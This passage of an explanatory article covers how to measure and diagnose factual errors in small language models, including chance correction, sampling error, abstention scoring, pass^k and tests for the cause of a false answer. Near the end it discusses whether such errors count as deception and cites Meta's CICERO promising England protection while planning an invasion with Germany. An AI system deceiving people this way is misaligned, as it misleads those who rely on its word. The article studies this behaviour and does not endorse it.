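|---|---|---|---|
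| ARC-Easy | 0.25 | 0.3876 | 0.1835 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.25 | 0.2807 | 0.0409 |
| MMLU | 0.25 | 0.3151 | 0.0868 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0 | 0.0455 | 0.0455 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0 | 0.0854 | 0.0854 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.2229 | 0.0884 |

Without the correction, the average would be 22%, and a program that picked letters at random and wrote nothing else would get 15%.

A corrected score of 0.087 means "the model knows 8.7% of the answers" only if the model knows some answers for certain and guesses blindly at the rest. A model that could rule out two of the four options on every question, and knew nothing more, would score 50%, or 0.33 after correction, without knowing a single answer. The correction also assumes that a model without knowledge can do no better than pick at random. If the right option is often the longest one, for example, the no-knowledge baseline is higher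 than 25% and the corrected score is too high.

ChatCORE is also a poor measure of factual knowledge, because two of its five tests are about maths and programming. It is not comparable with CORE, the base model's score in the same table, which averages corrected scores over 22 different tests. The drop from 0.2219 on CORE to 0.0884 on ChatCORE therefore doesn't mean that chat training destroyed more than half of what the model knew. CORE is useful for comparing base models with each other. In a note quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy gives GPT-2's CORE score as 0.2565 and reports that an improved nanochat can beat it after three hours of training, at a cost of about $73.

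### How far a score can move by chance

A test is a sample of the questions someone could have asked. If a model answers n questions and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the score it would get over many more such questions usually lies within two standard errors. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so nanochat's 31.5% has a margin of about 0.8 percentage points either way, and is clearly above chance. ARC-Challenge has 1,172, which gives its 28.1% a margin of 2.6 points. That score is only just distinguishable from guessing.

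HumanEval has just 164 problems. Between nanochat's two stages of chat training, its score rose from 6.7% to 8.5%, which means the model solved 14 problems instead of 11. Those three extra problems account for about a quarter of the increase in ChatCORE over the same period, from 0.0730 to 0.0884.

In Maher's comparison of two Chinchilla-1 checkpoints, seven of the 12 questions were ties. Only the other five are evidence of which checkpoint is better. The earlier checkpoint won three of them and the later one won two, a result that a fair coin would often produce. Even if the later checkpoint were clearly better and would win 70% of untied questions in the long run, it would still win two or fewer out of five about one time in six. A 5–0 result would also have been weak evidence, because one of two equally good checkpoints would win all five questions in one comparison out of 16.

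Ai2's *olmo-eval*, which introduces a testing program from the Allen Institute for AI, recommends comparing two checkpoints question by question, because this can reveal small real changes that an average hides. Suppose one checkpoint gets 315 out of 1,000 questions right and the next gets 335. If the second checkpoint gained 30 answers and lost 10, the improvement is very unlikely to be luck, because the difference of 20 is about three times its standard error, which is the square root of the number of changed answers (40). If it gained 210 and lost 190, the difference is only as large as its standard error, and the totals could easily have gone the other way. A weak model guesses a lot, so its answers change often and the second case is more likely.

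### Lower loss, worse answers

Loss has much less random error than an exam score because every token of the test text contributes to it. It is also easy to compute at every checkpoint. But a model with a lower loss does not always give better answers, as Thomas found after training over a dozen models about the size of GPT-2 small.

In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (July 2026), Thomas compared these models with OpenAI's originals in two ways. The first was their loss on about 20 million tokens of held-out web text. For the second, Thomas fine-tuned each model on the Alpaca instructions until its loss on separate examples began to rise, then had GPT-5.5 mark its answers to new instructions out of 100.

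| Model | Loss | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (OpenAI) | 3.23 | 41.6 |
| Thomas's model with the lowest loss | 3.42 | 19.3 |
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 3.50 | 26.7 |
| Thomas's model trained on educational pages | 4.17 | 18.7 |

On average, Thomas's best model assigned the right next token about 8% more probability than GPT-2 small did, but its answers scored seven points lower. The model trained on educational pages had by far the worst loss of the four but answered almost as well as Thomas's lowest-loss model.

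Part of the explanation is that a model's loss depends on the test text. Here that text came from FineWeb, the collection that most of Thomas's models trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the models trained on educational pages used only a selected part of FineWeb, so the test text was less like their training data. Thomas concludes that GPT-2 small is better than its loss suggests, especially since it has only 124 million parameters, compared with 163 million for Thomas's models.

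The $6 model is a more precise example of the same thing, because its card lists the number of questions in each test. Its loss on educational text was 3.08, compared with about 3.29 for OpenAI's model. Both scored about 29.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a scene. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage from a novel, the $6 model scored 23.2% and OpenAI's scored 32.6%, a gap more than ten times its standard error. The $6 model was slightly ahead on the two ARC science tests, but the difference was small enough to be luck. Educational pages contain few scenes from novels, so a model can become good at predicting educational text and remain poor at predicting fiction.

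#### Thomas's search for a cause

Thomas considered several other reasons for the gap. OpenAI's pages may have been of higher quality. OpenAI's models may also have finished pretraining better prepared to learn to follow instructions, since they needed only two passes over the examples, while Thomas's needed three to seven. Dropout, which switches off some of a model's activations at random during training, seemed unlikely to explain the gap, because a model Thomas trained with dropout was among the worst.

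The easiest explanation to test was that GPT-2 had trained on more text. Thomas trained one new model on 6.4 billion tokens, twice the usual amount, and another on two passes over the usual 3.2 billion. Both reached a loss of about 3.33, well below GPT-2 small's. Their answers scored 18.8 and 18.5, against 17.5 for the most similar earlier model and 25.7 for GPT-2 small. When GPT-5.5 marked the same answers again, the advantage over the earlier model shrank for one new model and grew slightly for the other.

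Thomas called the result inconclusive, and the experiment was small compared with the training it was meant to imitate. Thomas roughly estimated that OpenAI made about 42 passes over 10 billion tokens, or about 3,400 tokens per parameter, while the experiment's longer runs reached only about 40 tokens per parameter. In a fourth post, Thomas was still looking for the cause and had turned to the use of dropout during fine-tuning.

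#### What a single judge can miss

Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 30*, found that GPT-5.1's marks were not comparable between models when it marked each model's answers separately. An answer that names Sarah Palin as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* might get 5 points in one run, because she is at least a person, and 0 in the next. Thomas has since given the judge every model's answer to a question together, in random order. Marking the same answers again now usually changes a model's average by a point or two at most.

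That figure covers only the judge's variation. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l* (Thomas, 2026) reports much larger swings from other causes. GPT-2 small averaged 19.0 over three rounds of marking, but scored 24.9 after Thomas fine-tuned it again and collected new answers. Two other training runs used the same starting parameters, text and settings, and differed mainly in how the hardware split up the work. Their final losses were similar, but their average scores were 18.7 and 11.9. A seven-point gap between two models is therefore weak evidence by itself that one knows more. The case for GPT-2 small is that it scored higher than all of Thomas's own models in repeated rounds.

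The testing program also had a bug. It was supposed to restore the parameters from before the loss began to rise, but it had stored only a pointer to the current ones, so it always used the last version. After fixing this and using more of the held-out examples to decide when to stop, Thomas found that one model's score rose from 14.7 to 20.7, moving it from eleventh place to third. Thomas suspects that a wrong dropout setting had also lowered its score. GPT-2 small still scored higher, at 26.1.

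Even if the judge were perfectly consistent, it would be unclear what its score measures. The Palin answer can earn marks for its form, and a correct answer can lose marks for being wordy. Thomas once guessed that some models were "smart" but ignorant, while others, trained on educational text, were slow but knowledgeable. The scores weren't enough to tell whether he was right. A model trained on twice as much educational text as its predecessor usually scored slightly lower, which is hard to explain if the score mainly reflects knowledge. To measure factual knowledge, an evaluator would have to score factual questions separately, against reference answers.

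### Giving credit for "I don't know"

All the scores described so far give zero for both a false answer and an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can never gain by abstaining under such marking, since even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores more on average than no answer. They looked at ten popular tests and found that nine used right-or-wrong marking with no credit for "I don't know".

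They propose putting a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.5 an error costs 1 point, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The right-hand side has the same form as the chance correction. Correcting a four-option test for guessing amounts to charging a third of a point for every error, so that a blind guess is worth nothing on average.

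Suppose we test a weak model on 100 birthplaces with a threshold of 0.75. It has learned 20 of them and has a 5% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 24 | 76 | 24% | −204 |
| Declines when it lacks the fact | 20 | 0 | 20% | 20 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

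Ordinary accuracy puts the guesser first. With the penalty, it comes far behind a model that never answers at all.

#### Do open models follow the threshold?

The rule can only reward good judgement if the model acts on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from the chat training of four open model families. Moon asked them 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, every checkpoint scored below zero, losing an average of 0.23 to 1.08 points per question.

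Poor knowledge could explain much of that, because the checkpoints got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer all of them. Moon therefore tested whether they abstained more when errors were penalized more heavily, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. In the worst case, a checkpoint treated 40% of the questions inconsistently, for example by declining one at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one.

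The wording of the instruction had a much larger effect. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", average abstention at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. With this line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 still changed abstention by less than one point. The models were reacting to the offered phrase, so the 91% doesn't show that they had become more careful.

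Moon tested whether the models would follow the rule if they knew how likely they were to be right. Moon gave each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the rule, then asked it whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but the threshold hardly affected their decisions when they had to decide without this information.

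Taking the decision to abstain away from the model worked better. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, used P(True) to estimate the chance that each answer was right, and had a program discard the answers below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. At 0.75, it kept 17%, and 82% of those were right. This method was clearly better than the "I abstain" line at 0.5, but its advantage at 0.75 was too small to be sure of.

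Converting P(True) into a usable probability requires questions with known answers that resemble the test questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure PopQA questions, it scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than declining every question. For one 7-billion-parameter model, 100 labelled questions were too few to score above zero at that threshold, but 200 were enough.

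These models had far more training than a hobbyist's, and some of it taught them to decline. A nanochat model trained on conversations without refusals is even less likely to respond to a stated penalty. The formula is still useful for scoring such a model if the evaluator reads a negative score as a measure of how harmful its errors would be, not as evidence that the model weighed the risk and chose badly.

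### Right every time

A user who asks a question once gets one draw from the model's probabilities. If the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, single-try accuracy counts it as 60% right, but the user can't rely on it. Two other measures separate what a model can do from what it does dependably. pass@k is the chance of at least one right answer in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. With n sampled answers, of which c are right,

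$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If five of six samples are correct, single-try accuracy is 83%. Any four of the six include at least one correct sample, so pass@4 is 100%, but the chance that all four are correct is only 33%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 18 recent commercial models. The test has 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. The researchers sampled six answers to each question and calculated how often a model would get every question in a group right on four tries each, 16 tries in all.

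The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. On the stricter measure, which counts a group of questions only if all 16 tries are right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors were spread evenly over all the questions, even a model with 98% accuracy would get all 16 tries right in only about 72% of groups. The real figures are higher because the errors cluster in a few groups. Scores dropped much more for weaker models. In a comparison of 12 models, all almost always got at least one of the 16 tries right, but the share of groups in which every try was right was as low as 18.6%.

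The models score somewhat lower on these questions than they would on a random selection of easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People got 90.8% of the original questions right with pen and paper. About 73% of the models' wrong answers involved reading images, and the exam doesn't test recall of facts. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence about factual errors, but the measures work just as well for scoring such errors.

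Pass@4, which counts a question as correct if any of four attempts is right, can make a weak model look knowledgeable even when it is guessing. A model that guesses blindly on four-option questions would score 68% on pass@4, but only 0.4% if all four attempts had to be right.

Repetition alone does not catch every kind of guessing. At temperature 0, all the tries are the same, and a model that always answers "A" is right every time on a quarter of the questions. Evaluators can catch this by asking each question four times with the options rotated, so that the right answer appears once under each letter. A model that always answers "A" then gets only one try in four right on every question.

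## How to find the cause of a false answer and what to conclude from it

Chinchilla-1 placed Paris in the northern United States, but we can't tell from that sentence alone whether the model never learned where Paris is, or learned it and then sampled an unlikely word. The fix depends on the cause. More training can teach a missing fact, while a lower temperature is often enough to prevent a sampling error.

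### Eight causes and their tests

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The training text never stated the fact | Search the training text | No document states it in any wording |
| The fact appeared too rarely | Count its mentions, then train on text with more of them | The model learns the fact once it appears more often |
| The model had no room for it | Train a larger model on the same text | The larger model learns the fact, and the small one never does |
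| The model stores the fact but can't retrieve it | Supply the opening of a document that states it | The model completes the document correctly but fails a plain question |
| The question's format hides it | Compare a plain sentence with a chat question or lettered options | The right answer wins only in the plain sentence |
| The program drew an unlikely word | Ask many times and read the token probabilities | Most answers are right |
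| The model repeats a common misconception | Reword the question and search the text for the false claim | The same false answer keeps coming back, and the text often contains it |
| The model writes as an invented persona | Remove or change the persona | The answer changes with the speaker |

Some of these causes overlap. In Gu's experiments, smaller models needed more repetitions of a fact to learn it, so a fact can be too rare for a small model but common enough for a larger one trained on the same text. If the larger model gets the fact right, the small model's error could still be due to either rarity or lack of room. Training the small model on text where the fact appears more often can help distinguish the two. If it then learns the fact without losing others, it had room.

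The persona test can also mislead, because a new persona may only make a model vaguer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that changing GPT-3's instructions changed how often it avoided saying anything false, but not how often its answers were both true and informative.

### Paris, one test at a time

Nobody has published these tests for Chinchilla-1, so all the test results in this example are illustrative.

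Suppose we ask a model "Where is Paris?" 20 times at temperature 1, and it answers the United States nine times, France four times and somewhere else seven times. Unlucky sampling is a poor explanation for the false answers, because a model that gave France a probability of 90% would almost never name it only four times in 20. The answers also vary too much to come from a fixed misconception.

Next we reword the question as "Which country is Paris in?" and get much the same mixture of answers. We also reverse it and ask for the capital of France, and the model outputs "Paris" in 12 runs out of 20. To test whether this reflects knowledge of France, we should also ask for the capital of Norway. If the model outputs "Paris" about 12 times there too, it is just producing the name of a famous city.

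We can learn more by comparing each country's probability after "Paris is a city in" with its probability after "It is a city in", which doesn't name the city.

| Completion | After "Paris is a city in" | After "It is a city in" |
|---|---|---|
| France | 8% | 1% |
| the United States | 12% | 15% |

The name "Paris" makes France eight times as likely and the United States slightly less likely. So the model has learned a link between Paris and France, but the United States is so common in its training text that it is still the more likely answer. A model that had learned nothing about Paris would give roughly the same probabilities after both prompts.

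The fourth test is to have the base model complete "Paris is the capital of". If it gives France a probability of 60%, chat training or the chat format caused the error. If it gives only 10%, the base model was already weak on this fact. The files listed in *Chinchilla-1-73M* include only a fine-tuned checkpoint, so someone would have to ask Maher for the base model or repeat the pretraining. Giving the chat version a plain sentence is a poor substitute, since fine-tuning changed its parameters as well as the format.

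Searching the training text is easier. Maher pretrained the model on about a gigabyte of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. If Luxembourg is as common there as in OLMo-2's text, it appears about 950 times in the model's roughly 570 million tokens, and Paris should appear far more often. The search should also cover the false answer, because Maine and Illinois have real towns called Paris. If we found, say, 2,500 documents that mention both Paris and France, and 30 about an American Paris, the training text would contain plenty of evidence for the right answer, and a mix-up between two places would be unlikely.

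Finally, we continue the pretraining and test several neighbouring checkpoints, since the probability at any one of them might be temporarily high or low. Suppose the probability of "France" rises from 8% to 25% when the amount of text doubles, and to 60% when it doubles again. Then the model was large enough to learn the fact but needed more training. If the probability had stayed near 8% while a larger model learned the fact from the same text, the model's size would be the more likely cause.

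Maher's model card attributes the missing knowledge to size but reports no such test. There is some indirect evidence for undertraining. Nadkarni's OLMo-2 models had only just learned that Paris is the capital of France after billions of tokens, many times the number in Chinchilla-1's files, but those models were also much larger.

### Facts that a model stores but doesn't recall

If the model had completed an encyclopedia article about Paris correctly and still failed the plain question, the fault would be in recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how common recall failures are. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

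To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears. The model then either continued the text or answered a question that replaced the last sentence. If it was right more than half the time on either task, the fact counted as stored. For the fact to count as known, the model also had to answer four questions about it without the article. Two were direct (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two were reversed (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?).

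Google's Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters had neither stored nor learned to answer 85% of the facts tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts. The best first guess is therefore that a small model's false answer comes from a missing fact, and a large model's from a failure of recall. The Gemma models had long training, so an undertrained model of the same size would probably lack even more facts.

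The scoring rules make recall failures look more common than they might otherwise, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four.

Calderon and colleagues also found that rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, but reversing it often did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse, although reversed questions were no harder when they came with a list of options. An evaluator looking for a recall failure should therefore try reversing the question as well as rewording it. Letting the model reason before it answers is another useful check. In models built for reasoning, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and at most about 20% of those they had not stored.

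Repeated sampling can miss stored facts too. In another study, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge as the share of pairs in which a right answer scores higher than a wrong one:

$$K(q) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

Here Ω is the set of all pairs (a, ã), where a is a right answer to question q and ã is a wrong one, and S is a score. The score can be a token probability, as in the Paris comparison, or the output of a classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

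The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. By this definition, the classifier found an average of 40% more knowledge than the best score based on probabilities, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts. So a thousand wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks a fact. Training the classifier took about 2,000 labelled questions of the same kinds.

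A model can also recall each relevant fact separately and still combine them wrongly, as in Hu's questions about Einstein and Fermi. Hu and colleagues offer a formula for this:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_{\text{wrong}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}} \times \frac{c_{\text{wrong}}}{c_{\text{right}}}$$

where π is how common each association is in the training text and c is how strongly that association leads to its answer. If the text links special relativity to Einstein often enough, the model names Einstein even when the question rules him out. But the derivation assumes that the rest of the question doesn't change the balance between the two associations, which is close to assuming that the model ignores the deciding detail. The formula describes how such errors could arise, and the separate questions about each fact remain the real evidence.

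### Recognising an answer before producing it

The model in the Paris example has to make France more probable than every other country to name it, but a weaker link between Paris and France might be enough for the model to accept France when someone suggests it. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested whether models learn to recognise a fact before they can produce it.

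They invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six areas such as medicine and politics, and wrote ten training sentences for each fact. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. After each pass over the data, they asked every model to produce the answer and to judge both the right answer and a wrong one. Their recognition score averages accuracy on the two kinds of judgement, so a model that always answers "yes" gets only 50%.

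In all eight models, recognition improved before production. At some points in training, a model recognised facts well above chance but produced almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, but one 3.8-billion-parameter model still had it at the end. The training loss fell smoothly, so nobody could have spotted the gap from the loss curve.

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences. The models' ability to produce the invented facts fell sharply, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. In a separate experiment, they replaced the answer to each fact with a new one and continued training. The models soon produced only the new answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted both the old and new answers. The new sentences did not include any statement that the old answer was wrong.

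A checkpoint that answers "yes" when asked whether Hoibalbali is the cure may also answer "yes" when asked about its replacement. When testing any model on facts that change, a "yes" to the right answer therefore means little unless the evaluator also offers a wrong one.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using stock market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted it 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. The averages over all three sets of questions were:

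| Model | Produces the right answer | Accepts a true statement | Rejects a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |

The smaller model in each family was much worse at rejecting false statements. If half the statements are true, about 64% of those that Flash Lite accepts will be true. Nano accepted more of the false statements than of the true ones, so its "yes" was slight evidence against a statement. (Its zero for production is partly due to refusals, which it never extended to yes-or-no questions.)

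The experiment with invented facts started from finished chat models and trained them on short, explicit sentences, which were much easier to learn from than ordinary web pages. So we can't conclude from it that a model pretrained from scratch goes through the same stages. If it does, an early checkpoint may recognise many facts that it can't yet state, and a test of free answers would miss them.

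### Misconceptions copied from people

Training on more text should eventually correct Chinchilla-1's answer about Paris, because most of the text places Paris in France. It may not correct answers to questions that many people also get wrong. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 such questions, including whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model is likely to give because they are common in its training text.

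The best model in the 2021 TruthfulQA tests was GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. Larger models generally did worse. For the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3's answer was "You smash a mirror." The second-largest model's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest model's was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

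The scoring explains part of this trend. Empty or irrelevant answers counted as truthful, which helped the smallest models, while larger models gave more informative answers. But larger models also did worse when they had to choose between prewritten answers, where being vague couldn't help. The more likely explanation is that they had learned the training text better, including its superstitions.

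Another possibility was that the questions were tricky for GPT-3 in particular. To get 437 of them, the researchers had discarded any that GPT-3 consistently got right. However, as *Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out, the trend also appeared in other model families, which hadn't been used to choose the questions. Lin and colleagues also tried rewording the questions, which barely changed the scores. When they instead changed one to three words so that a question kept its form but no longer involved a misconception, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. For example, the mirror question might be changed to ask about smashing a plate.

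These checks also work for a single answer. A model that repeats a misconception should give the same false answer in several wordings and get the control right. A model that lacks the knowledge will often get the control wrong too. Lin and colleagues give an example of missing knowledge in which GPT-3 answered that 1,241 × 123 is 14,812. The correct answer is 152,643. GPT-3's answer is not a popular misconception, and better learning should remove the error.

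During training, one kind of error can therefore become more common while the other becomes less common. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested the Pythia models at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. Scores on the multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA fell as training went on, and fell faster in the larger models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, also classes TruthfulQA as a case of unwanted imitation. An early checkpoint may avoid repeating the superstition about mirrors only because it hasn't learned the superstition yet.

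This trend did not last. Evans, Chua and Lin report in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) that the strongest models now tend to score highest, and that base models also seem to improve with size. Chat models score well above base models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training teaches them to prefer the true answer. Larger models may also have learned more text that debunks misconceptions, though nobody has shown that this explains the improvement.

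A high multiple-choice score may come partly from flaws in the test. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without using the questions. Evans and colleagues released a version with two options per question to prevent this. Even on that version, *Judging by the Cover* reports that a simple classifier can distinguish true answers from false ones using six features of the text, such as length, hedging and negation. Evans and colleagues found that models scored similarly on the old and new versions, so the models they tested were probably not relying much on the flaw they fixed. For a weak model, an open question about a misconception, followed by a control, is still more informative than a multiple-choice score.

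### Whether to call it deception

On the traditional definition of lying, a model's false answer is a lie only if the model believes the answer is false and gives it so that the listener will believe it. The clearest example in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England its protection if anyone invaded there.

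To support such a charge against a chat model, an evaluator would first have to show that the model could produce the true answer in the same situation. Tests for stored facts can help but aren't enough, because many of the models in Hu's study had stored the facts that determine the answer and still chose the wrong scientist, with no sign that the error served a purpose. The evaluator would also have to show that the false answer does serve a purpose, for example by showing that it appears only when a lie would be useful.

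Park and colleagues count a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. This definition is broader because it doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions. They exclude ordinary confabulation, so Chinchilla-1's answer about Paris probably wouldn't qualify. But they do count imitated misconceptions, since a model that repeats the claim about knuckles is predicting text instead of telling the truth.

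The evidence needed here is a pattern of false answers that push readers towards particular beliefs. The pattern has to follow from what training rewarded, and readers have to be likely to believe the answers. The claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis meets this last condition because many people already believe it, but few would believe that Paris is in the United States.

It is hard to say exactly which errors this definition covers. A base model names a birthplace for Anna Weiss because such text usually continues that way, which is also why it repeats a superstition. Park and colleagues could reply that guesses about birthplaces vary, while misconceptions lead everyone to similar errors. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how the errors are distributed, not on any difference in how the model produces them.

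A third position is that the model produces output without regard to truth, so it is neither telling the truth nor hiding it. Park and colleagues discuss a related argument by Emily Bender and her co-authors, who call language models "stochastic parrots" that predict words without understanding them. A fair test of this position would compare true and false statements that are equally common in the training text and equally natural in wording. It would support the position if the model assigned both kinds equal probability, whereas higher probability for the true statements would mean that the model was tracking more than frequency.

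Indifference fits the early checkpoints in Chan's study, which chose the more famous country even when the question asked for the smaller one. It fits the models in *Inside-Out* less well, because their activations contained information about which answers were right, but that information doesn't show an intention to mislead. The illustrative results suggest that the Paris error comes from a half-learned fact, so calling the error a lie would suggest the wrong remedy.

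### What a report on an early model should state

The wording of a report decides what readers can conclude from it. A useful report on an early model would include:

- the number of parameters and training tokens, the source of the text, and the checkpoint's step
- whether the model is a base model or a chat model, and what it trained on after pretraining
- the exact prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, and how many runs there were
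- how someone chose the printed examples
- the number of questions, the scoring rule, the no-knowledge baseline and the margin of error
- the probabilities of the true and false answers, where they are available
- results from neighbouring checkpoints, and which possible causes nobody tested

Maher's card covers the first two points well, apart from the token total, but it doesn't give the temperature or the number of runs for the answer about Paris. A fuller version, with illustrative numbers, might read: "In 20 runs at temperature 1, the chat model placed Paris in the United States nine times and in France four times. We did not test the base model." This is less striking than "fabricates facts with high confidence", but a reader could check it and compare it with the next checkpoint's results.

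A report on a model should not treat fluent writing as evidence of knowledge. The $100 nanochat wrote like a vet after a kind of training in which models learn a professional manner far faster than facts about dogs. A report that praises a model's "clear explanations" should state separately how many of them were true.

One false answer also doesn't show that a model is generally ignorant. Even GPT-5 fails to recall many facts it has stored, and a weak model may have learned a country's capital but not its currency. An evaluator can call a model ignorant of geography only if it scores no better than the no-knowledge baseline on a set of geography questions. False answers, however many, can't show that a model is dishonest unless someone has also tested whether it had the truth available.

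Results from an early checkpoint also may not hold for the finished model. A model will often learn missing facts with more training, while misconceptions may become more common before chat training reduces them. A model can also lose an ability. In one of Michaelov and Bergen's tests, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including any misspelling or wrong word. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia was among the best at this partway through training, but its score then dropped.
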